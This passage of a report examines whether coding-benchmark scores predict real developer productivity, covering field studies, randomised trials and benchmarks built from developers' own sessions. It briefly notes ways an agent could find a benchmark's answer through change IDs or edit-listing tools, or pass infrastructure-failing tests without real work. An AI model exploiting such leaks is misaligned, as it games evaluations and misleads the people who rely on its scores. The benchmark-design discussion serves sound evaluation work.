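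The order of larger models can also reverse from one benchmark to another. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first on SWE-bench but fell behind GPT-5 on Aider Polyglot. But a strong model can also keep its lead across most tasks. On EDIT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first for every kind of edit except making code faster.

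Shibaev and colleagues accept that models from a clearly stronger class tend to win on most tasks, and they don't conclude that benchmarks are useless. In their own results, the original Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters beat the one with 7 billion on all five tests. They expect problems when someone chooses between models with similar scores or considers one tuned for a single kind of task. Their evidence comes from small open models working without an agent's tools. Large companies train on a much wider range of tasks and usually report gains on many benchmarks at once, which Shibaev and colleagues regard as stronger evidence of a general improvement.

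## Whether developers get more done with higher-scoring models

Developers can prefer a model without getting more work done with it. In January 2025, Reiter wrote in the blog post *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?* that he knew of no data on whether models that do well on SWE-bench help engineers more in their jobs. The most direct evidence since then is *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), a study of developers who lost access to a strong model and then got it back.

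### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, but a US export control directive cut off all customers' access from June 12 until July 1. Most users moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. That 10.8-point gap is too large to be chance, but Fable 5 led by only 6.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On Terminal-Bench, one in five Fable 5 runs switched to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal.

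Developers normally choose their own model, so a comparison of models also reflects who uses each one and for what. During the suspension, a government decision changed everyone's model at once, while the people and their projects stayed the same.

Claude Code can add a line naming the model to a pull request. Hua used these lines to find 297 developers who had opened at least one pull request with Fable 5 in its first three days, and checked which of their pull requests were merged within seven days. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers whose pull requests named Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

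The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Suppose the merge rate of Fable 5's users fell from 93% to 90% when the suspension began, while the comparison group's fell from 92% to 91%. Something that affected both groups probably explains one point of the three-point fall, so the estimated effect of losing Fable 5 is a two-point drop. The estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the suspension.

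To adjust for differences between developers and between days, Hua fitted the equation

merged = αᵢ + γₜ + β₀P0 + β₁P1 + β₃P3 + error

Here "merged" is 1 for a pull request merged within seven days and 0 otherwise. αᵢ adjusts for developer i's usual merge rate, and γₜ for anything that affected both groups on day t. The other terms apply only to Fable 5's users. P0 marks the two weeks before the release, P1 the three days with Fable 5, and P3 the two weeks after its return, so each β measures a difference between that period and the suspension. The average of β₁ and β₃ is the estimated effect of access to Fable 5.

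Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). As a check, β₀ compares two periods in which nobody had Fable 5, so it should be close to zero. It was −2.6 (−6.2 to +1.1), which is compatible with zero but larger in magnitude than the estimated effect of Fable 5. Evidently, changes of this size can appear in the data even when access stays the same.

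The group also did not use Fable 5 for every pull request when it had access. Fable 5's name appeared on 82.3% of the group's pull requests in the first three days, 0.9% during the suspension and 26.9% after access returned. A rule that let subscribers use at most half of their weekly limit on Fable 5 until July 7 may explain some of the low use in July. On average, access raised use by about 54 percentage points. Dividing the effect of access by 0.54 gives an estimated gain of 2.7 points for each pull request that used Fable 5, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

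The study covers only a small part of these developers' work. Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description. During the suspension, 253 of the 297 developers opened pull requests, but 84 opened any with a Claude line, and pull requests with that line made up about 7% of the group's total. Nobody can tell which agent, if any, wrote the rest. If developers gave their harder jobs to another company's agent during those weeks, the easier jobs left for Claude would have hidden part of the loss.

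Hua therefore repeated the analysis with every pull request by the same developers, and the estimate was +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). Fable 5's name was on only 14% of these pull requests in the first three days and 2% after its return, so even a large benefit would barely have affected the estimate. Only one of more than a dozen variations gave a statistically significant gain, of +3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1). That variation included all pull requests and gave each developer equal weight.

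### Upgrades to newer Claude models

Hua also studied developers who switched to a new Claude model when it came out, comparing their pull requests from the week before with those from the week after. Across five upgrades, with 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). The table also includes a sixth upgrade, Sonnet 4.6 to 5, which didn't meet Hua's inclusion rule because it had too few developers of one kind.

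| Upgrade | Developers who switched | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro (points) | Change in merge rate (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 115 | 10.9 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 113 | 4.9 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Sonnet 4.6 to 5 | 193 | 5.1 | +1.8 (−0.6 to +4.3) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 404 | 10.0 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 458 | 10.7 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
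| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 118 | 18.1 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |

The two largest gains on the benchmark came with the two largest falls in merge rate. This is weak evidence that higher-scoring models lower the merge rate, since every interval includes zero. One of the falls may be due to a fault in Claude Code, which reduced the quality of both Opus 4.6 and 4.7 just after the release of 4.7.

These developers chose to switch, unlike those in the suspension, and their work changed at the same time. The share of their pull requests that went to their own repositories rose from 64.3% to 74.5%. Adjusting for this left the estimate at −0.9 points. Subtracting the change among developers who kept using another Claude model gave −1.1 points, with a wider interval of −3.1 to +0.9.

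Hua also counted each developer's weekly merged pull requests, this time across six upgrades. Developers who switched gained 2.4% relative to those who did not, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%.

### What merged pull requests measure

In the week before the five upgrades, 95.0% of the switching developers' pull requests were merged within seven days, so no model could have raised that rate by more than five percentage points.

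In the suspension analysis, the merge rate had slightly more room to rise, since about 8% of all pull requests by Fable 5's users went unmerged in those weeks. But the estimate has a standard error of about 1.45 points, so the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least 4.1 points (2.8 standard errors). Fable 5 would have had to turn about half of the unmerged pull requests into merged ones to have an effect that large.

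In most cases, a merge also doesn't mean a second person approved the code. Hua examined 2,019 pull requests more closely and found that the developer who opened the request also merged it in 95% of cases, and that 90% had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. These merges mostly show that the developer considered the work finished. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches that had passed all the tests, so a model that writes cleaner code might do better with reviewers without changing Hua's results.

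A merge rate doesn't measure the amount of work either. If a better model let a developer do twice as much work of the same quality, merging 38 of 40 pull requests instead of 19 of 20, the merge rate would still be 95%.

Hua responds to the first of these problems by pointing out that other measures had more room to improve and didn't. About three quarters of pull requests were merged within an hour, and that share changed by 0.0 points both with access to Fable 5 (−5.8 to +5.8) and after the upgrades (−1.9 to +1.8). Among pull requests with automated checks, 19% failed at least one, and the upgrades changed that share by +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0). Developers who had at least one unmerged pull request before an upgrade didn't improve relative to similar developers who kept their old model.

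These results make it unlikely that the upgrades greatly improved the pull requests, but they don't show how long each pull request took to write. A developer who spent 20 minutes correcting an older model's code might need only five with a newer one, and the finished pull request could look the same, pass the same checks and be merged just as quickly.

If developers use some of that saved time to write more code, the weekly count should rise. The count has no upper limit, so it is a better test of whether they get more done, but it is imprecise. By the same 80% standard, the study could reliably detect only an increase of about 11% or more. A 5% increase is well within Hua's interval and would be worth having for a company with hundreds of developers.

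Starting to use a coding agent is a much larger change than upgrading its model, and it does show up in counts of merged pull requests. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January 2026. These engineers merged 24% more pull requests than expected without the tools (14.5% to 33.7%), and the increase lasted through the four-month study. A model upgrade that added a fifth of that benefit would raise the count by about 5%, which is probably too small for Hua's study to detect.

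Hua's measure also understates percentage gains for developers with few pull requests. It uses the logarithm of one plus the number merged, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. A developer who goes from two merged pull requests to three has merged 50% more, but adding one to each count makes the increase 33% (from 3 to 4). Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out that such counts also reward people for splitting their work into small pieces.

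Merge rates are even less reliable for ranking models when different people use each model. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, projects merged 91.7% of the pull requests that named Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those that named Fable 5, so ranking by merge rate would put the weaker model first. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same repository, Opus 4.8's lead shrank from 2.6 points to 0.9 and was no longer statistically significant, so much of the original lead came from differences in who used each model and where.

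### Why a better model might not add much

Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents work that the older model can already do. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, more than half said they could fully hand off at most 20% of their work, and they mostly gave Claude low-stakes tasks that were easy to check. Harder benchmark tasks that only the new model can solve would then be unlike the work developers request.

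This would explain why nearly all the pull requests were already being merged before the upgrades. It also fits Hua's finding that developers didn't seem to give the new models harder work. Their task descriptions stayed about as long as those of developers who kept their old model, mentioned about as many files and were no more likely to be for new features. But these are crude measures of difficulty, since a two-line description can be for a spelling correction or for a change that takes a day to work out.

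If the explanation is right, the benefits of a better model may take longer to appear than the one week covered by Hua's upgrade analysis, because developers first have to discover which jobs they can now hand over. Anthropic's session data show that what people ask for can change a lot within six months. Following the same developers for several months after an upgrade would be a better test, though other models and product changes would arrive in the meantime.

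### Assigning people to different models

Researchers can assign models at random to keep developers' own choice of model from skewing the comparison. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *The RealHumanEval* with 243 programmers, 80% of them computer science students. They had 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could, including algorithm problems, data manipulation and changes to existing code. Some had an autocomplete assistant, some had a chat assistant, and a control group had neither. The assistants did not see the task descriptions, so programmers had to convey what they wanted through their code or messages.

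The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, and a small and a larger version of Meta's CodeLlama. GPT-4o came out later, so its users were recruited separately and not assigned at random. Programmers without an assistant took an average of 400 seconds per task. Those with the small CodeLlama took 10 seconds longer, while the larger CodeLlama saved 64 seconds, GPT-3.5 saved 78 and GPT-4o saved 60. Only the saving with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant.

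HumanEval scores separated the weakest model from the rest but poorly predicted how much time people would save. Among the chat assistants, the larger CodeLlama scored 19% higher than the smaller one, and its users were 22.8% faster (interval 2.8% to 38.7%). GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger CodeLlama, but its users were only 8.3% faster (interval −11.2% to 24.6%). Mozannar and colleagues suggest that benchmark gains may stop bringing practical benefits after a certain point. However, the two intervals overlap widely and each group had only about 25 to 35 people, so the real time savings could have been similar.

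No assistant significantly changed the number of tasks completed. The average participant finished only 3.6 tasks, so saving a minute on each would rarely leave time for another. Similarly, a developer could save a few minutes on every job without finishing more pull requests that week.

Programmers' preferences also poorly predicted how fast they worked. They accepted 5% of the larger CodeLlama's autocomplete suggestions, 9% of the small one's and 15% of GPT-3.5's, even though people with the larger CodeLlama were faster than those with the small one. They complained that the larger CodeLlama's suggestions often ignored the surrounding code. Its chat answers also took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models'. Programmers rated chat as much more helpful than autocomplete, although they performed about equally well with either.

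The difference between 5% and 9% could be chance, so this is only modest evidence that preference and speed differ. Still, it is a reason not to use votes like those in Copilot Arena to measure productivity. A programmer may accept a suggestion and then delete it. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama stayed in the code more often than the small model's, so retention matched the time results better than acceptance did.

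A larger experiment, in other professions, found that newer models save more time. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Each worked with one of 13 randomly assigned models or with none. A model released one year later was associated with 8% less time per task, or about two minutes.

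The saving was 10.7% per year on analysis and writing, and 4.8% on tasks that required several steps with outside tools, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The smaller figure was not statistically significant. It may be more relevant to coding agents, which do much of their work with tools. But participants had only a chatbot with limited tools and had to do most of the steps themselves, while a coding agent can run commands and edit files.

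Part of the 8% may also come from having any assistant. Merali treated people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, the earliest date on the scale. If the calculation included these people, their slower work would make the trend look steeper even if all 13 models were equally useful.

Better models didn't lead to better finished work in this experiment. On their own, the strongest models averaged grades above 6 out of 7 on the analysis and writing tasks, but people who used them averaged about 4.3, the same as people who used weaker models. Merali suggests that people made the best models' answers worse by editing them. Developers who rewrite good code to match their own habits could lose part of a model's advantage in the same way.

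*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 300 professional translators worked with 13 models. They worked 12.3% faster for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. These experiments make it plausible that stronger models help people in general, but neither included software development or compared time saved with coding benchmark scores.

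### Model changes inside coding products

*The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation* (Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer, 2024) found that work on software projects increased after an older upgrade. GitHub Copilot initially supported Python but not R, a language for statistics, so the study compared changes in the number of commits to 1,187 Python packages and as many matched R packages.

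After Copilot's launch in October 2021, the Python packages gained about 5.6 commits per quarter relative to the R packages. After GitHub upgraded the underlying model in June 2022, they gained another 2.1. Most of the extra commits changed existing code without adding new functions.

The better model may not have caused all of that second increase. Copilot's technical preview also ended around June 2022, so more people could use it. Yeverechyahu and colleagues followed projects, which can gain commits from new contributors even if each developer does no more than before. The result also dates from when Copilot mostly suggested lines of code, and models may have had more room to improve on everyday work.

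Companies can test models more directly by giving them to randomly chosen users. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) describe 20 such tests completed at Microsoft. Each compared a candidate model for Copilot's inline suggestions with the system then in use. The researchers checked whether candidates with higher benchmark scores had done better with users.

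One of the benchmarks was a version of HumanEval in which the model fills gaps in existing code. The company measured useful output as the number of characters that users accepted and still had in their code five minutes later. The rank correlation between the benchmark score and this measure was 0.22 in the first phase of development and 0.36 in the second. None of the links between benchmarks and user behaviour was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

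Each correlation is based on only eight to ten tests. The candidates were also versions of the same model, so their real differences may have been small. A benchmark that failed to rank these candidates could still identify a much stronger model. But the company had to choose between candidates like these, and benchmark scores were of little help.

On another of the company's benchmarks, candidates with higher scores tended to have more of their suggestions dismissed. The rank correlations between score and dismissals were 0.84 and 0.60 in the two phases, compared with 0.25 and 0.05 for accepted suggestions. Higher-scoring candidates also tended to show more suggestions, so the benchmark may have partly measured how often a model made suggestions.

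Changes to the editor could matter as much as changes to the model. With the final model alone, users dismissed 12.2% more suggestions than with the old system and kept 11.6% fewer characters after five minutes. Microsoft then changed how the editor handled the same model's suggestions, for example by not showing ignored ones again. With those changes, users dismissed 10.1% fewer suggestions than with the old system and kept about as many characters, with no significant difference. Both changes in dismissals were barely significant, but the drop in kept characters with the model alone is harder to attribute to chance.

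A model can also help by being faster. In a test with users of a code editor, *Diff Diffusion* (2026) compared two models that predict the developer's next edit. Users accepted about the same share of suggestions from each, but they accepted 9.6% more lines with the newer one, whose typical response time was 39% shorter.

Comparisons of whole products are harder to interpret. Engineers in Murphy-Hill and colleagues' study merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI, and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code, than they did in weeks when they used neither. But they had different access to the two tools and chose whether to use them, so they may have used each tool for different work. The researchers work for Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub makes Copilot CLI, and note that this may have influenced their interpretation.

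### Trials that compare AI with no AI

Most trials with developers compare working with an AI assistant to working without one. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) cites trials at three companies in which 4,867 developers completed about 26% more tasks with AI. This result doesn't show how much a better model would add. Suppose a developer finishes 10 tasks a week without AI, 12 with an older model and 12.5 with a newer one. A trial comparing the newer model to no AI would show a 25% gain, but upgrading from the older model would add only about 4%.

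METR's 2025 trial also compared work with and without AI. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

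In a February update, METR (2026) reported a second experiment with later tools. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among ten developers from the original trial (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among 47 new developers (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

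The change from 19% slower to 18% faster can't be credited to better models. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, only some of the original developers returned, and they submitted different tasks. They also used newer agents, which let some of them do other work while the agent ran and made task times hard to record.

Developers' own estimates suggest large improvements. In a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR doubts that the gains were that large, and participants in its first trial were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower.

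A trial could compare models by letting developers submit their own tasks and randomly assigning each to an older or newer model. More developers might agree to take part, since nobody would have to work without AI. But the difference between two models is probably smaller than the difference between AI and no AI, so the trial would need to be much larger. METR's 246 tasks gave an interval of about 18 points on either side of its estimate. If task times varied as much in the new trial, narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side would take roughly 3,400 tasks.

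## Benchmarks built from developers' own sessions

A/B tests, which randomly assign developers to different models, take weeks at Meta, according to Jha and colleagues. Several companies have therefore started turning their developers' past requests into benchmark tasks that any model can attempt. These benchmarks start from real sessions, whereas SWE-TaskFlow reshapes public benchmark tasks to resemble sessions. A benchmark also needs a copy of the code without the finished change and tests that check whether another model's solution works, neither of which is in a session log.

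### From a request to a test at Meta

REAP, the pipeline behind Meta's Harvest benchmark, starts with conversations between developers and one of the company's coding assistants. The assistant logs which code the developer accepted from it and kept in the merged change, so REAP can match each request to the change it produced. REAP discards any change that came from more than one conversation. For Harvest, Jha and colleagues also kept only conversations with a single message from the developer, which they left unedited. One developer asked the assistant to find every use of anonymizedType and add a new type by following an existing example.

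Next, REAP removes the accepted change by reversing only that change in the current code. Going back to an old version of the project, as SWE-bench does, would be difficult at Meta because the company's code search covers little besides the current version and some of Meta's tools expire after as little as 30 days. The reversal fails if later work has altered the same lines, so Meta has to keep replacing old tasks with new ones.

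The benchmark must also keep the agent from looking up the answer. REAP drops prompts that mention the accepted change by its ID number, because an agent could find the change in Meta's records. Jha and colleagues warn that a tool for listing recent edits could also reveal the solution, because the list would include the reversal.

A language model then sorts the prompts into 17 types and drops those that tests can't check. Compared with human judgements on 100 prompts, it wrongly dropped ten and wrongly kept three, so its mistakes mostly make the benchmark smaller.

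For each remaining task, a Meta service retrieves existing tests that the change probably affects and that pass on the current code. An agent reads them and removes those with no real connection to the change. Even two of the researchers agreed on only 70% of cases before discussing them, and the agent matched their final decision on 86%.

Finally, REAP runs each test three times on the code without the change. The first two runs are warm-ups, because early runs often fail when the test environment has not started properly. The test counts as fail-to-pass only if the third run fails and the log shows no known infrastructure fault. The warm-ups don't protect against tests that fail at random, so a test that randomly fails one run in ten still has a 10% chance of getting through this step, unless Meta has already flagged it as unreliable.

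An earlier version of the pipeline ran the tests once before checking whether they were relevant. It included tests that had failed only because of infrastructure problems, which an agent could later pass without changing any code. Checking relevance first fixed much of this problem and raised the number of tasks from 108 to 132.

Five models attempted Harvest three times each and solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks on average. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished within about one percentage point. That gap is one or two tasks, no larger than the variation between runs of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored clearly lower. Jha and colleagues trust the separation between these groups but not the order of the top three, so Meta would have to choose among those three on other grounds, such as cost.

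### Joining sessions into one task

Harvest leaves out work that developers specify over many messages. SessionFarmer, the pipeline that Lu and colleagues used to build CropChat, was designed for that kind of work. It uses data from SWE-chat, which saves a checkpoint at each commit with a list of the sessions open at the time. An open session may have nothing to do with the commit, since a developer can ask an unrelated question in another window.

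SessionFarmer first groups neighbouring checkpoints that share a session and are at most 24 hours apart. A language model reads each session alongside the committed code and must cite the messages or edits that contributed to that code. SessionFarmer keeps the session only if the model finds a contribution in all three separate readings, which happened in 1,926 of 2,572 cases. In two more readings, the model divides each group into pieces of work with one goal each. SessionFarmer keeps a piece only if its first and last commits are the same in both readings.

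An agent then writes a complete task statement from the sessions, leaving out requirements that the developer later withdrew. It must cite the messages that support each requirement. To measure how much the later messages matter, Lu and colleagues had the agent write new statements from less material for the 34 tasks that span several sessions. Statements based on the first message alone fully covered 26% of the requirements, compared with 54% for the first session and 75% for the whole record. The last figure is below 100% partly because the grading was strict about requirements that the statements expressed in other words.

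The tests also have to be written from scratch, because 57.9% of the original changes didn't touch any test files. One agent makes up to five faulty copies of the original solution, each breaking one requirement. Another agent writes tests without seeing these copies. The original solution must pass the tests, while the old code and every faulty copy must fail.

In one task, a server had a list of permitted internet addresses. An empty list was supposed to let everyone in, while a list containing only address ranges was supposed to block addresses outside those ranges. One faulty copy treated a list of ranges as empty. The faulty code passed the agent's first tests because they included no such list, so the agent added one. Across the benchmark, the first usable tests missed 271 of 1,307 faulty copies, about a fifth.

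Tests can also be too strict, as in the benchmarks OpenAI audited. To check for this, a separate agent running on the same model as the test writer attempts each task without seeing the original solution or the tests. The agent that wrote the tests then judges whether the attempt is correct, and revises the tests if their results don't match its judgment.

Lu and colleagues measured the combined effect of the revisions on 30 tasks whose tests had changed, with GPT-6 Astra judging which solutions were correct. The share of GPT-5.6 Terra's correct solutions that the tests rejected fell from 68% to 34%, but the share of incorrect solutions they accepted rose from 8% to 24%. Average accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions rose from 61.9% to 70.8%, which is between SWE-Bench Pro (63.8%) and DeepSWE (76.3%). The revised tests are therefore about as reliable as those of established benchmarks,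 but they still misjudge many solutions.

CropChat has 242 tasks from 61 repositories in 14 languages, though TypeScript and Go account for 72% of the tasks. A single project, Entire.io's command-line tool, supplied 19% of the tasks. Kimi K3 with the Codex harness had the best score, 39.3%. For 26% of the tasks, all 36 attempts failed, and some of those tasks probably have tests that reject correct solutions.

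GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the statements and tests and made the trial attempts, which could favour OpenAI's models if they tend to solve problems in similar ways. Kimi K3 still led both OpenAI models with every harness.

### Other ways to use developers' requests

Chi and colleagues built EDIT-Bench from edits they collected from 458 users of their editor extension. Five experienced programmers wrote the tests, and a second programmer checked each one. The team had first tried a coding agent, but it often wrote tests that looked for particular text in the code instead of running it, so they kept the agent only for installing the software each test needed. The problems are public, and a model solves one by passing all of its tests.

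Microsoft's DevBench uses developers' activity to decide what to test, but its tasks are synthetic. Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) started with records of more than a billion code completions. They took a sample weighted toward suggestions that developers had rejected or heavily edited, labelled 3,000 of them and derived six categories, such as using a library correctly or continuing a pattern. Three language models then wrote new tasks in those categories, which kept users' code private. Human reviewers most often rejected tasks for being too simple or too much like textbook exercises.

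The 1,800 tasks are split evenly across six programming languages, so Python and JavaScript make up a third of the benchmark, though they account for about 55% of the recorded completions. Anyone can download the tasks and run them.

DevBench scores each completion by hidden tests, by similarity to a reference answer and by a language model's rating of its relevance and helpfulness. The tests and the ratings rank models very differently. GPT-5.5 passed the tests most often, at 43.5%, but its average rating was 6.11 out of 10. Mistral Medium 3.5 passed 32.1% and had the highest average rating, 9.22. The ratings agreed fairly well with people's scores for the same completions (a rank correlation of 0.81), so code can look useful to a reader and still fail the tests. Kumarappan and colleagues don't report which ranking is closer to what developers accept in use.

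CursorBench uses a tool called Cursor Blame to trace committed code back to the request that produced it. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* reports that these requests come from Cursor's own engineers. The prompts stay short and vague. In one example from Anthropic's customer story, the prompt is an error trace followed by the word "fix", and in another the user blames the wrong part of the program.

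CursorBench has changed a lot since March. Cursor lists only editing, refactoring and bug fixing for version 3.0. It later added planning, code review and questions about how code works, and then longer tasks in version 4.0. According to TestingCatalog, the scoring covers code quality, efficiency and behaviour as well as correctness. The benchmark therefore includes some of the work that Harvest leaves out, but Cursor publishes only the results, not the tasks.

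### What filtering removes

Many requests in real sessions are hard to turn into tests. The table shows how much material three of the benchmarks started with and what their builders left out.

| Benchmark | Starting material | Final tasks | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDIT-Bench (Chi and colleagues) | 2,672 accepted edits | 109, before translation | Most programming languages, small or stylistic edits, ambiguous requests |
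| Harvest (Jha and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of code changes | 132 | Explanations, documentation, visual changes, conversations with several messages |
| CropChat (Lu and colleagues) | 5,851 sessions | 242 | Documentation, sessions outside Claude Code, changes outside 100 to 5,000 lines |

EDIT-Bench kept about one in 25 accepted edits. Just over 1,700 of the accepted edits were in Python or JavaScript, and about 470 of those were varied and difficult enough to use. The last step, writing working tests, eliminated a larger share of the remaining edits than any earlier step.

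Many of these exclusions bring back differences between benchmarks and real use. Developers often ask for explanations, but neither Harvest nor CropChat includes these requests. Most messages belong to conversations with several turns, which Harvest also excludes. Among the types of work Harvest includes, Meta's test-relevance step kept only about 60% of tasks that remove unused code, because deleting code rarely makes a failing test pass.

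Vague requests also become less common. Chi and colleagues dropped problems that remained ambiguous even with the highlighted code. The dropped problems may have been among the most revealing, since the problems that most models failed had much shorter instructions than usual. CropChat removes vagueness altogether. Its median task statement is about 348 words, more than ten times the average first message at JetBrains and longer than the average issue in SWE-bench.

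CropChat's minimum of 100 changed lines excludes many everyday jobs. Half of the accepted changes in Harvest had 39 lines or fewer, so more than half of Meta's tasks would probably be too small for CropChat. The median change in CropChat is 411 lines. Both benchmarks consist of real work, but a model could do better on one than the other simply because it is better at small or large jobs.

All three benchmarks also start from code that a developer accepted or committed. If an assistant failed and the developer gave up, there is no accepted change to build a task from, so the benchmarks miss some of the cases where a better model would help most. The remaining tasks can still be hard, since developers may have corrected the assistant many times before committing, and the best model fails most CropChat tasks.

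The filtered benchmarks keep some features of real use that public ones lack. Harvest's prompts contain Meta's internal vocabulary and refer to earlier changes without explaining them, and many of its tasks are in Hack. EDIT-Bench keeps users' short instructions and highlighted code. A team that cares about one of these features may learn more from such a benchmark than from SWE-bench, even if the benchmark's mix of tasks differs from the team's own.

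### Private tasks and their owners

Private tasks are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. Meta's code is private, and the company can keep adding tasks that date from after a model's training ended. CropChat and EDIT-Bench are public, so future models may be trained on their solutions. But researchers can inspect public tasks for mistakes, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Nobody outside Meta or Cursor can audit Harvest or CursorBench this way.

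Even a private benchmark's material can end up in a model's training data, especially when the benchmark's owner also trains models. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that an earlier copy of the company's codebase had accidentally entered that model's training data. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor left the score out of the announcement and said it had removed the data for future models. Outsiders probably would not have discovered the problem without that disclosure.

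SpaceX has since bought Cursor for $60 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor*. Cursor trains its Grok models jointly with SpaceXAI and uses Grok 4.7's CursorBench score to advertise the model. Cursor therefore sells some of the models it ranks, while also writing the test, choosing the settings and publishing the results.

The choice of reasoning settings can change which model scores highest. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's earlier model, Composer 2.5, scored 63.2% on CursorBench. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher at their highest reasoning settings (64.8% and 64.3%) but lower at their default settings (61.6% and 59.2%). On several independent benchmarks, Composer 2.5 came third behind the same two models.

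Cursor's current ranking doesn't obviously favour its own models. On December 1, 2026, version 4.1 of the leaderboard had Gemini 4 Neon first at 65.4%, while Grok 4.7 scored 48.6% and came eighth of 12 models, each ranked at its best setting. The leaderboard also lists the average cost per task, which was $10.67 for Gemini 4 Neon and $48.11 for Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, where it scored 61.3%.

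Commercial disputes can affect which models a benchmark includes. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published in August, OpenAI said it planned to stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed November 12 as the date. The newest OpenAI model on CursorBench's December leaderboard is GPT-5.6 Sol, although GPT-6 Astra came out in September. The dispute may be why Astra is missing, and developers can't use CursorBench to compare it with its rivals.

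### Testing on a team's own code

A team can avoid some of these problems by using its own completed work. Shayanfar and colleagues suggest starting with past changes of the kind the team wants to give an agent, and keeping the original request, the code before the change, the accepted solution and any tests. Requests without tests should stay on the list as known gaps, because dropping them without a record could make the evaluation easier than the work it is meant to represent.

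The team can then compare these changes with the reference solutions in a public benchmark, using the same measures of spread, novelty and centrality. One underlying figure is the share of a project's directories that a change touches. A change to files in src/auth and src/api touches three directories, counting src itself, which is a share of 0.06 in a project with 50 directories. Another figure is the share of the past 180 days' commits that touched any of the same files. A team whose changes usually affect frequently changed, shared files would learn little from a benchmark whose tasks mostly add new files.

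The information in the request also matters. FEA-Bench gives the agent the names and inputs of the functions it must write, while FeatBench does not. FeatBench would therefore be a more relevant test for a team whose developers normally describe only what users should see. But a benchmark that matches a team's changes on all these measures can still fail to predict success on the team's code, because the measures leave out unclear requirements and knowledge of the business. Shayanfar and colleagues have not yet tested their method in a company.

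If no public benchmark is close enough, the team can build tasks from its own changes. Automation makes this easier, but each CropChat task still took an average of 1.8 hours of computer time and 18 million input tokens, including those used on rejected candidates. The same pipeline produced CropEnterprise, a private benchmark. Engineers at the company behind it accepted the task statement in all 52 reviews that reached that stage.

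The team should run each candidate in the product its developers would use, since the harness can change the score. It should also repeat every task several times to average out luck within a task, but only more tasks can show whether a lead would hold on other work. Suppose that, in a set of 60 tasks, model A solves 12 that model B fails, and B solves six that A fails. A's lead is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of √(12 + 6 − 6²/60)/60, or about 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 240 tasks and the same proportions, the standard error would be 3.5 points and the lead would be fairly convincing.

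Shayanfar and colleagues also recommend reading the solutions, especially those much larger or smaller than the reference solution. Changes to extra files may be necessary or unrelated to the task, and a very short solution may have passed only because the tests missed something. Claude Opus 4.6's successful solutions tended to be larger than the reference on FeatBench and smaller on FeatureBench.

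An A/B test can then compare the best two candidates in real use. If developers keep 60% of an agent's changes and a better model would raise this to 65%, the test needs about 1,470 changes per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It needs about 350 if the better model would raise the share to 70%. Both numbers would be higher if changes by the same developer tended to succeed or fail together. A small team may never collect that many changes, but it can use the benchmark to rule out weak models before asking developers to try them.

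### Whether these benchmarks predict use any better

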